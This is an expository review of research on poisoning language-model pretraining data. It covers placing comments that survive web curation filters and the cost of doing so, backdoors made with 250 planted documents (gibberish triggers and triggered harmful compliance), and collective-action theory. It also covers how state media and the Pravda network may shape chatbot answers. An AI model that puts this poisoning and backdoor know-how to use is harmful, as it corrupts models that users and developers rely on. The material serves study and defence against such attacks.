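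### How little depends on the comment

The filters pass 5.5% of the pages with placed comments and 7.2% of the pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from replacing ordinary comments with adversarial ones. Pages with comments also pass at a rate similar to that of other web pages. About 12% of them pass the rule-based and language filters, while the figures from Ettinger and colleagues imply about 15% for all the pages that went into Dolma 3.

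The likely reason is that these filters score whole documents, and a comment of about 40 words is a small part of most pages. Repeatedly revising the comments did not significantly raise their survival either. A commenter controls only a few lines of what the filter scores, whereas a producer in the strategic classification model chooses all of it. Whether the page survives therefore depends mostly on what other people wrote.

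The share of pages that survives curation can vary widely between pipelines. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the public pipelines behind three datasets and ran raw Common Crawl pages through them. FineWeb's pipeline kept 8.7% of the pages, C4's 15.3% and DCLM's 0.2%.

They also tested the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent text and code containing deliberate errors. Human checkers found errors in 68% of a sample. FineWeb's pipeline kept 13.0% of the text, C4's kept 50.8% and DCLM's kept 0.1%. FineWeb and C4 kept a smaller share of raw web pages, partly because only 28% of those pages were in English. Most rejections came from a single rule about the form of the text, which removed genuine technical documentation even more often. None of the pipelines rejected text for being wrong. Poison Fountain's code survived more often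 than its text. The filters of the StarCoder2 code dataset passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

These estimates come from laboratory reconstructions, but Zhang and colleagues compared one with a released dataset. They used pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in endless generated pages. Two Common Crawl snapshots from 2025 contained 36 pages from one such trap. The rebuilt FineWeb pipeline keeps 3.0% of archived pages from that trap, so about one of the 36 should remain. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb made from those two snapshots, more than 443 million documents, and found one. A single page is weak evidence for the estimate, but it shows that such text does reach a real pretraining dataset.

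### Advertisements and rewritten documents

Outsiders can also put words on other people's pages by buying advertising space. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Automated advertising networks fill a slot only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves that code without running it, so the archive contains empty placeholders. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes the same obstacle for a network of Chinese propaganda sites, whose articles also load only when a browser runs the code and are therefore missing from the archived pages.

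A crawler that runs a page's code does little better. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, 76% of the ad slots filled with a frame from another site, whose contents browsers keep separate from the surrounding page. About 6% of slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. P(captured) is effectively zero for these advertisements, so no budget is large enough to get their text captured. The result does not cover sponsored articles or other promotions that the site's owner puts into the page.

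Placed text may also have to survive the Wikipedia-style paraphrasing that some developers apply to filtered pages. To test this, Graf and colleagues placed four kinds of harmful text in pages that had already passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages in that style. Three of the four kinds were backdoors, which teach a model to misbehave whenever a particular string of characters, the trigger, appears.

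| Placed text | What had to survive | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one brand or company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

In the third case, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents, even though the trigger usually disappeared. Paraphrasing is supposed to discard odd wording and keep the meaning, so it removes most backdoors but leaves most opinions intact. Paraphrasing would do little against a hearing-aid maker that praises its own device in ordinary sentences.

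### Survival as a tax on producers

If an attempt costs c, the expected cost of one included document is

c / P(include).

At an overall survival rate of 0.13%, it takes about 744 attempts to get one document included. Each stage multiplies the number of attempts needed by one divided by its survival rate. The scarcity of comment sections multiplies it by 29, text extraction by 1.4, the rule-based filters by 3.5, the language filters by 2.5 and the quality filter by 2.1.

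The formula includes the full cost of a comment even for pages where posting is impossible. A producer can usually see that before writing anything, so a more realistic formula separates the cost of inspecting a page, a, from the cost of posting a comment, b. The expected cost per included document is then about 744a + 25b. Suppose an automated system spends a hundredth of a cent to inspect a page and one cent to post a comment. Each included document costs it about 33 cents. Someone who writes each comment by hand, at $2 apiece, pays about $50 in posting costs alone. (These prices are invented.) Because curation multiplies whatever the producer already spends, it adds much more to the cost of careful work than to the cost of spam.

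A producer with its own website avoids the factor of 29 because it can always post there. But one company's site has far fewer pages than the web's comment sections, and the developer can exclude it by blocking a single address.

Graf and colleagues use the formula to judge whether an attack is practical. Another team had found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model. Getting 250 comments into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts, or roughly 6,300 posted comments if the attacker skips pages that don't accept them. An attacker could reach either number with automated commenting.

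The filters also remove most text that nobody placed strategically. Suppose 1% of pages with comments contain a placed comment. If 5.5% of those pages pass the filters and 7.2% of the others do, pages with placed comments still make up 0.77% of the surviving pages. The filters mean that someone must place text on many more pages for each one that is included, but they reduce the placed text's share by only about a quarter. To reduce the share further, a developer needs a step that removes placed text more often than ordinary text, such as one that considers who could write on the page.

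### What the surviving text does to a model

Getting text into the corpus helps a producer only if it changes the model. Graf and colleagues tested separately whether it does, using text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3. The placed text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then post-trained the models on ordinary examples of chat and safe behaviour, with no placed text.

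The test used pairs of answers that differed only in which company they favoured, and measured how often the model gave the higher probability to the one favouring the promoted company. Models trained without placed text did so a little more than half the time. The table shows the increase over such a model, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest sizes.

| Parameters | Share of tokens placed | Before post-training | After post-training |
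|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the placed text clearly changes the larger model's preferences, even at the lowest rate. Most of that change is gone after post-training. At the highest rate, the smallest model keeps about 40% of the shift and the largest keeps about 14%. The remaining shift in the largest model does not grow steadily with the amount of placed text. Each figure comes from 20 test questions for each of three pairs, so differences of two or three points may be partly noise.

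Those results are for text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues also tried an unlabelled question and answer, which looks more like an ordinary comment. This was the least conspicuous text, and its effect lasted through post-training in the smallest models but almost disappeared in the two largest. At the 0.1% rate, it shifted the smallest model by 17.7 points before post-training and 9.0 points afterwards, while the largest model shifted by 18.2 points before and −0.3 points afterwards.

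The design came from *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which reported a less reassuring result. Models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on data containing 0.1% placed text, were consistently biased towards the promoted products and false claims even after post-training. The two experiments differ in their post-training data, the length of training and the wording of the placed text, and neither shows which of these differences explains the disagreement. All the models are also much smaller than commercial ones, which undergo far more extensive post-training.

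Even the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested, 0.001%, is high for a full-sized corpus. In the final Dolma 3 mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, it comes to about 59 million tokens. If each comment appears once in training and is roughly 50 tokens long, that is 1.2 million comments about a single pair of companies. A seller would have to post about 30 million comments for that many to survive curation, and few could do so without anyone noticing.

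However, a model may respond to the amount of placed text rather than its share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same rate, the largest model's training data contained 20 times as much placed text as the smallest's. That could explain why the 0.001% rate shifted the largest model by 11.2 points before post-training and the smallest by 3.0, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of more placed text from the effect of model size.

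## Why a small number of documents can be enough

The experiments on rival companies did not show whether a model responds to the number of placed documents or to their share of the corpus. If it responds to their share, the same influence requires more documents each time developers enlarge their corpora, whereas if it responds to the number, the same few documents are enough at any corpus size. Their influence may instead depend on how much other text there is on the same subject, in which case the rest of the corpus hardly matters.

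### The same 250 documents at every size

Early pretraining experiments measured poison as a share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues point out that the earlier team trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers train larger models on more. Their own experiments therefore fixed the number of poisoned documents while the models and corpora grew.

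They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

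The researchers designed the documents to create a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size tested, but 100 documents were not enough for the backdoor to work.

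The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, but the effect stayed about the same. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution because they learn from fewer examples.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the team kept training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. As the share of poisoned samples varied from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished assistant to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones were needed. However,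 further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the team did not test whether any of the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training.

### Why a belief is harder to move than a trigger

Only the 250 poisoned documents contain the trigger, so the rest of the corpus contains no evidence about what should follow it. The experiment varied these documents' share of the corpus and found that it hardly mattered, but in every model's training data they made up all the text on their subject, the trigger.

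A claim that one hearing aid is better than another competes with reviews, forum posts and the rival's own pages. If a developer collects ten times as much of the web, it will probably collect about ten times as many of those pages. A belief also has to appear in answers to questions phrased in many ways, while the backdoor only has to respond to one string. Souly and colleagues note that they studied a narrow set of backdoors and that more complex behaviour may need more data. Their result shows that a very small share of a corpus can have a large effect, but it doesn't establish how many documents it would take to change what a model believes about a subject that other people write about.

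### A bound on what a coordinated group can do

Research on algorithmic collective action, in which people coordinate changes to their data to steer a model, provides a theory that includes competing text. It reverses the roles in strategic classification, because a group anticipates how the developer's algorithm will learn. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues wrote *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023) with gig workers and other platform users in mind, and its main results concern classifiers.

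In their model, a group controls a fraction α of the training examples. It adds a signal, such as an unusual phrase, to each of its examples and gives them all the same target label. The group succeeds on a new example if adding the signal makes the classifier choose the target label. S(α) is the proportion of new examples on which this works. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the guarantee as

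S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ · ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε).

- **ξ** is the share of everyone else's examples that already carry the signal. A rare signal has a small ξ.
- **Δ** measures the competing evidence. Among other people's examples with the signal, it is the share that have the most common label minus the share that have the target label, taken at the version of the signal where this gap is largest. It is 0 if the target label already leads and 1 if every such example has the same other label.
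- **ε** measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one, and is 0 for a perfect classifier.

The 2024 revision by Hardt and colleagues corrected how the guarantee depends on ε. For a perfect classifier, the guarantee is simply

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ · Δ.

Suppose the group controls 0.1% of the documents, one in 100,000 of the others contains its phrase, and all of those documents support a different answer. Then α is 0.001, ξ is 0.00001 and Δ is 1. The fraction (1 − α)/α is 999, so the guarantee is 1 − 999 × 0.00001, or 99.0%. With an imperfect classifier (ε = 0.05), the guarantee falls only to 98.9%.

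In a corpus of 100 million documents, the group has 100,000, and about 1,000 others contain the phrase. The possible loss of 1% is 1,000 divided by 100,000. The size of the corpus cancels out, so the possible loss depends on how many documents by other people contain the phrase, relative to how many documents the group has.

A perfect classifier gives each input the label that most often accompanies it in the training data. Suppose that 40 pages compare a maker's hearing aid with a rival, both little known, and that 30 favour the rival and 10 favour the maker's. The rival leads by 20, so the maker needs 21 new pages in its favour to reverse the majority. If 400,000 pages compared two famous products with the same split, the maker would need 200,001. Hardt and colleagues prove their guarantee by averaging this condition over all the versions of a signal. The guarantee requires more than a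 bare majority because a group's examples may be spread unevenly among those versions.

The table shows how large a group must be for a guarantee of 90% in a corpus of 100 million documents, if the classifier is perfect and all the competing documents support the same other answer.

| Other documents that contain the phrase | Documents the group needs | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (about 10) | 100 | 0.0001% |
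| 1 in 100,000 (about 1,000) | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (about 100,000) | 990,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 (about 900,000) | 9.1 million | 9.1% |

This is why it takes fewer documents to change what models learn about rare phrases and thinly covered subjects than about well-covered ones. A hearing-aid maker that invents a name for its noise-reduction technology may write nearly every page that mentions it, but to change what models associate with the words "hearing aid", it has to outweigh decades of other people's writing.

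*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) treats each version of the signal separately. Each has its own resistance, which depends on how often the group uses it and how strongly outsiders' data support other labels. As the group grows, it overcomes these resistances one after another, so its guaranteed success rises in steps. The group's absolute size matters as well as its share, because a larger group can pool more data and estimate more accurately which strategy will work. The error in its estimates shrinks with the square root of its size, so a group needs 100 times as many members to reduce the error tenfold.

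### Résumés with an unusual dash

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model to label each résumé with information technology skills, and had the group insert an uncommon dash after every 20 words. When the group could also change the labels, it reliably controlled the model's output by altering fewer than 125 résumés, less than 0.5% of the training set. Changing the spacing of the dashes made little difference, as the theory predicts for a symbol nobody else uses.

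A group that cannot change labels can still add its signal to examples that already have the target label. The guarantee for a perfect classifier is then

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(p·α)) · ξ,

where p is the lowest probability of the target label for any kind of example. If p is 10% and the other numbers stay as before, the guarantee falls from 99% to 91%. In the experiment, this strategy needed about 10% of the résumés in the target category, which was between 1% and 5% of the dataset. That was enough to get the target skill onto the model's list of predictions, but it did not reliably become the top prediction. Success rose sharply when the researchers randomised some of the other labels, which weakened the competing evidence. It fell when they trained the model for less time, so a better-trained model was easier to steer.

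A small group still has to form. Hardt and colleagues suppose that each member gives up c to join and gains S(α), the group's success rate, while people who stay out get a fraction γ of that gain. Joining is then worthwhile only if S(α) is greater than c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and γ is 0.5, nobody has a reason to join until the group is large enough to succeed more than 40% of the time. For essayists who want future models to learn an argument, γ is close to 1, because they all benefit if the model learns it, whoever did the writing. They therefore have little reason to join. A company that owns all of its pages doesn't need to recruit anyone.

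### Where language models depart from the theory

The guarantee applies to pretraining by analogy. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so a small majority in its training data can reverse its answer completely. The same majority may shift a language model's answers only slightly, because the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. A web author writes both the phrase and the claim attached to it, much as a group in the theory sets both the signal and the label, but a document has no single label to count.

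The perfect classifier in the theory also counts the evidence for each input separately. A language model uses the same weights for related phrases and subjects, so what it learned about medical devices in general may strengthen or weaken what it learns about one hearing aid. Pages on other subjects can therefore be competing evidence without containing the phrase, and neither ξ nor Δ includes them.

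The theory also sets no minimum number of documents. If nobody else uses the signal, ξ is 0, and the guarantee for a perfect classifier is 100% even for a single document. But 100 documents were too few in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, although nobody else used their trigger. A producer may therefore need enough documents for the model to learn the association at all, which took between 100 and 250 for that backdoor, and enough to outweigh whatever others have written. The second requirement matters only if others have written about the subject, and if many have, it is likely to take far more documents than the first.

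The theory also measures success only on inputs that contain the signal. A hearing aid maker can easily attach praise to its invented product name, but most buyers will ask which hearing aid is best, in words that millions of pages already use. Influence over a rare phrase has little value unless people use the phrase or the model produces it unprompted.

Hardt and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a group can steer a model trained by gradient descent to almost any chosen set of weights. Gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step during training, and the group must see the current model and choose new data at every step. Someone who publishes a page months before training begins can't do that.

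### Damage to the model as a whole

Some attackers want a model to work badly in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's predictions of clean text get worse as r, the poisoned share of its training tokens, increases. They trained models similar to Olmo with and without poison, at higher rates than in most research on backdoors, and found that the relative rise in perplexity was roughly

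C · r^a.

The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed during training and with the size of the model. Halder and colleagues find this surprising because training moves a model towards a point where its error is lowest. A little poison shifts that point by a distance proportional to r, and if the error varies smoothly, it rises near its lowest point with the square of the distance. The exponent should therefore be 2, so that a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. They prove that the exponent must be a whole number whenever the training objective depends smoothly enough on r, so a fractional exponent needs another explanation.

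One proposed explanation is based on rare, extreme examples that carry useful information. Suppose a learner limits how much any one example can count. A low limit discards some of the useful information in the extreme examples, while a high limit gives poisoned examples more influence, and the best compromise depends on r. This compromise has an exact solution for a simple linear regression with many separate features, in which the chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q). A smaller q makes extreme examples more common.

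The answer depends on how much data there is for each feature. When data are thin, each feature has only a few clean examples. With the limit set at τ, the loss from discarding information is proportional to τ^(−q), and the loss from poison is proportional to r·τ². The two balance when τ is about r^(−1/(q+2)), which makes the damage proportional to

r^(q/(q+2)).

When data are ample, every feature has many clean examples, and the damage at the best limit is proportional to

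r^(2−2/q).

If q is 2, the exponent is 0.5 when data are thin and 1 when they are ample, so cutting the poison to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth in the thin case and to a hundredth in the ample case. With thin data, most features receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can overwhelm the few clean ones on a feature it reaches. With ample data, every feature receives some poison, but the clean examples dilute it. For q above about 1.24, a small amount of poison does more damage when data are thin.

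This resembles the difference between thinly covered and well-covered subjects, although the theory concerns the average quality of predictions, not the success of a backdoor or a sales pitch. The exponents are proved only for the regression model. Halder and colleagues connect them to language models through several hypotheses about training, and say that the behaviour at very low poison rates needs more experiments.

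### Groups that get in each other's way

The basic guarantee assumes a single group whose members all follow the same instructions. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with members who made mistakes, such as inserting the wrong character or putting the right one in the wrong places. In some cases, success fell from nearly 100% to just under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the résumés and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate, even though the larger group had more correctly altered résumés (0.30% of the dataset compared with 0.225%). The mistakes therefore seem to have done more harm than leaving those résumés out would have. A company that generates its pages from one template can avoid such errors more easily than a loose movement of volunteers.

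Another group can harm a campaign more than its own careless members can. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) had two groups plant signals in résumés at the same time, each with its own target. In some cases, groups that succeeded almost 100% of the time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when both acted. They note that even campaigns with seemingly separate goals can interfere with each other, because both change the weights of the same model.

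Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend the guarantee to any number of groups. For a perfect classifier, they subtract a further penalty of

(overlap) × (combined size of groups with other targets) / (size of the group itself).

The overlap is an upper limit on how often one group's documents carry another group's signal. Suppose five active groups each control 0.1% of the corpus, the overlap is 10%, and the rest of the corpus is as in the earlier example. If three of the other four groups share a group's target, its penalty is 0.1 and its guarantee is about 89%. If none do, the penalty is 0.4 and the guarantee is about 59%. Two rival hearing-aid makers who write about the same comparison have a much higher overlap. If they write the same number of pages and every page makes that comparison, the penalty is 1 and neither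 has any guarantee.

In that version, allies mainly avoid causing a penalty. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* shows how they can also help. It compares how often a group uses each version of a signal with how strongly every other group's data support a different label for that version. When another group supports the same label, this measure of opposition becomes negative and adds to the first group's strength. Each group can calculate its own guarantee without knowing the others' strategies, though it must then assume the worst about them. The predictions held for classifiers trained on synthetic and US census data. None of these experiments on several groups involved pretraining a language model.

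### Limiting the influence of each document

A developer can also change how the model learns, to limit how much one document can affect it. One way is differential privacy, which was designed to protect personal information. It is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome only slightly. The usual method calculates the adjustment each example would make to the weights, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total.

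Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, studied how private training affects collective action. Shrinking the adjustments weakens the group's push in its chosen direction, and the added noise deflects it. They proved lower limits on a group's success that depend on its size and the privacy settings, and found in experiments with several datasets that private training made classifiers harder to steer. A group could still succeed under strict settings, but it needed more members or stronger incentives to join.

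The formal guarantee gives little protection against 250 coordinated documents, because it weakens quickly as the number of coordinated records grows. In the simplest version, if one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^b, k records can change it by up to e^(kb). If b is 0.1, one document can change a probability by at most about 11%. For 250 documents the limit is a factor of e^25, or about 70 billion, which rules out almost nothing. Any practical protection has to come from the shrinking and the noise.

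The method also has a drawback for honest writers. Solanki and colleagues note that more noise makes a model less useful. The loss would probably be greatest for facts that appear in only a few documents, because the method treats a maker's claims about an obscure hearing aid the same as a doctor's only page about an obscure disease.

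## Evidence from state media, propaganda networks and individual authors

In the poisoning experiments, researchers wrote and planted the text themselves, but governments have published coordinated text on the open web for years. Researchers can look for this text in real training data and in models that people use. The most detailed investigation so far is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May. It combines six studies, five of them about China. The researchers changed a model's training data in only one of the six, so only that study directly tests whether state media changes a model's answers.

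### Chinese state media in a training dataset

Waight and colleagues started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The first is 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had traced to scripts written by the central government. The second is 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. The researchers then looked for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl.

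They counted a document as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in one of the articles. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did. About 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total, matched. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

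CulturaX contains 41 times as many of these matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio overstates how common state media text is relative to Wikipedia text, because it counts copies of state wording on any site but counts Wikipedia only on its own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, documents matching state-coordinated media still outnumbered those matching Wikipedia by 12 to 1.

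Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would remove little of the text. Deduplication doesn't solve the problem either, since CulturaX had already been deduplicated and most matching documents share only some passages with an official article.

Commercial developers don't release their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. This worked for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, depending on the model, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. Official language is formulaic, so a model could complete some phrases without having trained on them, but this is less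 likely because the official openings had more varied continuations in CulturaX than the ordinary ones. The models therefore probably trained on this text, although the test cannot show whether it affected their answers about politics.

### A model before and after reading scripted news

To measure the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, and another on ordinary Chinese web pages. The unscripted articles matched the scripted ones in broad topic, year and length. The researchers post-trained every copy on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English, and asked it, in Chinese, 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government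 than the answer of a Llama 2 without the extra pretraining.

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Each example had at most 512 tokens, for a total of at most 3.3 million. Unscripted state news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 examples of scripted news, the model described China as a democratic country, while the copy trained on 64,000 examples of ordinary web text still described it as autocratic.

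This is good causal evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers. The comparison with unscripted news also shows that the Chinese language and the general subject don't fully explain the change. The 80% figure measures how often the answers shifted, not how far, so a slight shift in every answer would count as 100%. But when GPT-4o rated answers individually, the share it rated as positive about China also rose most after scripted news.

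The experiment is less informative about the size of the effect in commercial models. The scripted news came at the end of pretraining, and models tend to be influenced more by recent training data. Llama 2 had also seen very little Chinese text before, so the new articles had few Chinese documents to compete with, much as in a data void. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a later model, gave similar results.

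The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. It was weaker in English. If state media has influenced commercial models in the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants rated the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions. When language models judged the answers instead, the figure for questions about China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5's answers, 84.0% for GPT-4o's, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet's and 88.2% for those of the larger Claude Opus. The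 gap also appeared with questions that users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. Chinese text that officials didn't script may also be more favourable to the government, and developers may post-train their models differently in each language. The Llama experiment suggests that part of the gap would exist without scripted articles, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made that model's answers more favourable. But those pages came from a censored web, so they don't show what Chinese text would look like without state control.

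The last study extends the comparison to 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The researchers asked four commercial models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour those in power, compared with the answers in English. The pattern largely disappeared when they asked about the United States or China instead, so these languages don't produce more favourable answers about governments in general.

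This result is a correlation across countries, and it can't separate the effect of publishing favourable text from the effect of preventing or removing critical text. Governments with controlled media do both, and both would make a model more favourable to them. In the theory of collective action, censorship reduces the competing evidence, so the same number of official articles has more influence. State outlets also often leave their articles free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block crawlers.

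The models in the paper were old by the time it appeared. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers describe repeating their analyses on newer models, including GPT-5.5, and finding the same patterns. The cross-country comparison, which now covers 38 countries, again found more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. If state media is the cause, its influence isn't limited to early chatbots. It is harder to judge how much the effect changed between generations. In the phrase test, for example, output was limited to 256 tokens for the newer models and 64 for the older ones, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, so their completion rates aren't directly comparable.

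None of this shows that the Chinese government was trying to influence language models. Almost all the scripted articles predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and their authors were writing for newspaper readers. In Good Authority, the researchers report no evidence that governments had deliberately targeted models, though they expect governments to try. A government that already pays for a propaganda campaign could influence models at almost no extra cost, which would give it another reason to expand the campaign.

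### The Pravda network in chatbot answers

The evidence of deliberate targeting is stronger for the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that began in 2022. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated their output at 3.6 million articles a year. Yet few people read the sites, and one of the English ones averaged 955 visitors a month. The project concluded that the network probably exists to influence language models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

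The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt meant to elicit misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither.

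The 33% does not measure the network's own influence, because Pravda sites copy their stories from elsewhere and a chatbot could have found the same claim at its original source. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim, and chatbots sometimes included such links while refuting the claim. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. A third of the prompts simulated a user trying to get false answers, so the total is a poor guide to what ordinary users see.

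In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a smaller test with different results. From locations in Britain and Switzerland, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, repeating each one to allow for random variation. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

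The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. Fourteen of the 34 citations came from prompts adapted from NewsGuard, and the other 20 from prompts about detailed stories found only on Pravda sites. None came from the 96 answers to prompts about widely debunked claims. The explanation fits one of NewsGuard's own examples, a question about why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. There was no ban, so reliable outlets had little reason to write about one, and a search for it would mostly find sites that had spread the story.

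But data voids don't rule out grooming. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce citations for all kinds of prompts. However, a network would be more likely to succeed first on subjects that few others cover, which is the pattern they found. It can also invent a story to create a void and then fill it, and they acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially. Their results are better evidence that people asking ordinary questions will rarely encounter the network's claims than that nobody is trying to spread them.

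The network's purpose is also uncertain. Its small audience suggests that people are not the intended readers, but Alyukov and colleagues note that Russian disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor paid for volume might publish millions of unread articles whether or not they affected any model.

Both audits mainly concern retrieval. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the report came out on 6 March. No developer could have pretrained a model on that article and released it in that time, so the chatbot must have found it by searching. The other answers may have come partly from the models' weights, but neither audit separated this from retrieval.

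### From a web archive into a model's weights

DFRLab, a research unit of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, audited Common Crawl for signs that the Pravda network could also affect models' weights. The archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site provides a sitemap, a file that lists its pages, which makes it easy to crawl, but the archive contains only a small part of what the site publishes.

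Articles that enter the archive must still survive filtering and deduplication. About 3.8% of the documents that the Olmo team started with did. At that rate, about 1,500 of 40,000 articles would remain. The real number could be lower, because the network republishes other people's text and deduplication removes copies. Even 1,500 articles would be a very small share of the English text about the war in Ukraine, but they could be most of the text about a story that only the network tells.

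DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model that had not been through post-training. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so DFRLab could not test whether those articles had changed the model. It could test older propaganda by giving the model the opening of a text and checking whether the model continued it word for word.

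| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 articles by November 2025 | Too recent to test |
| Article on the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
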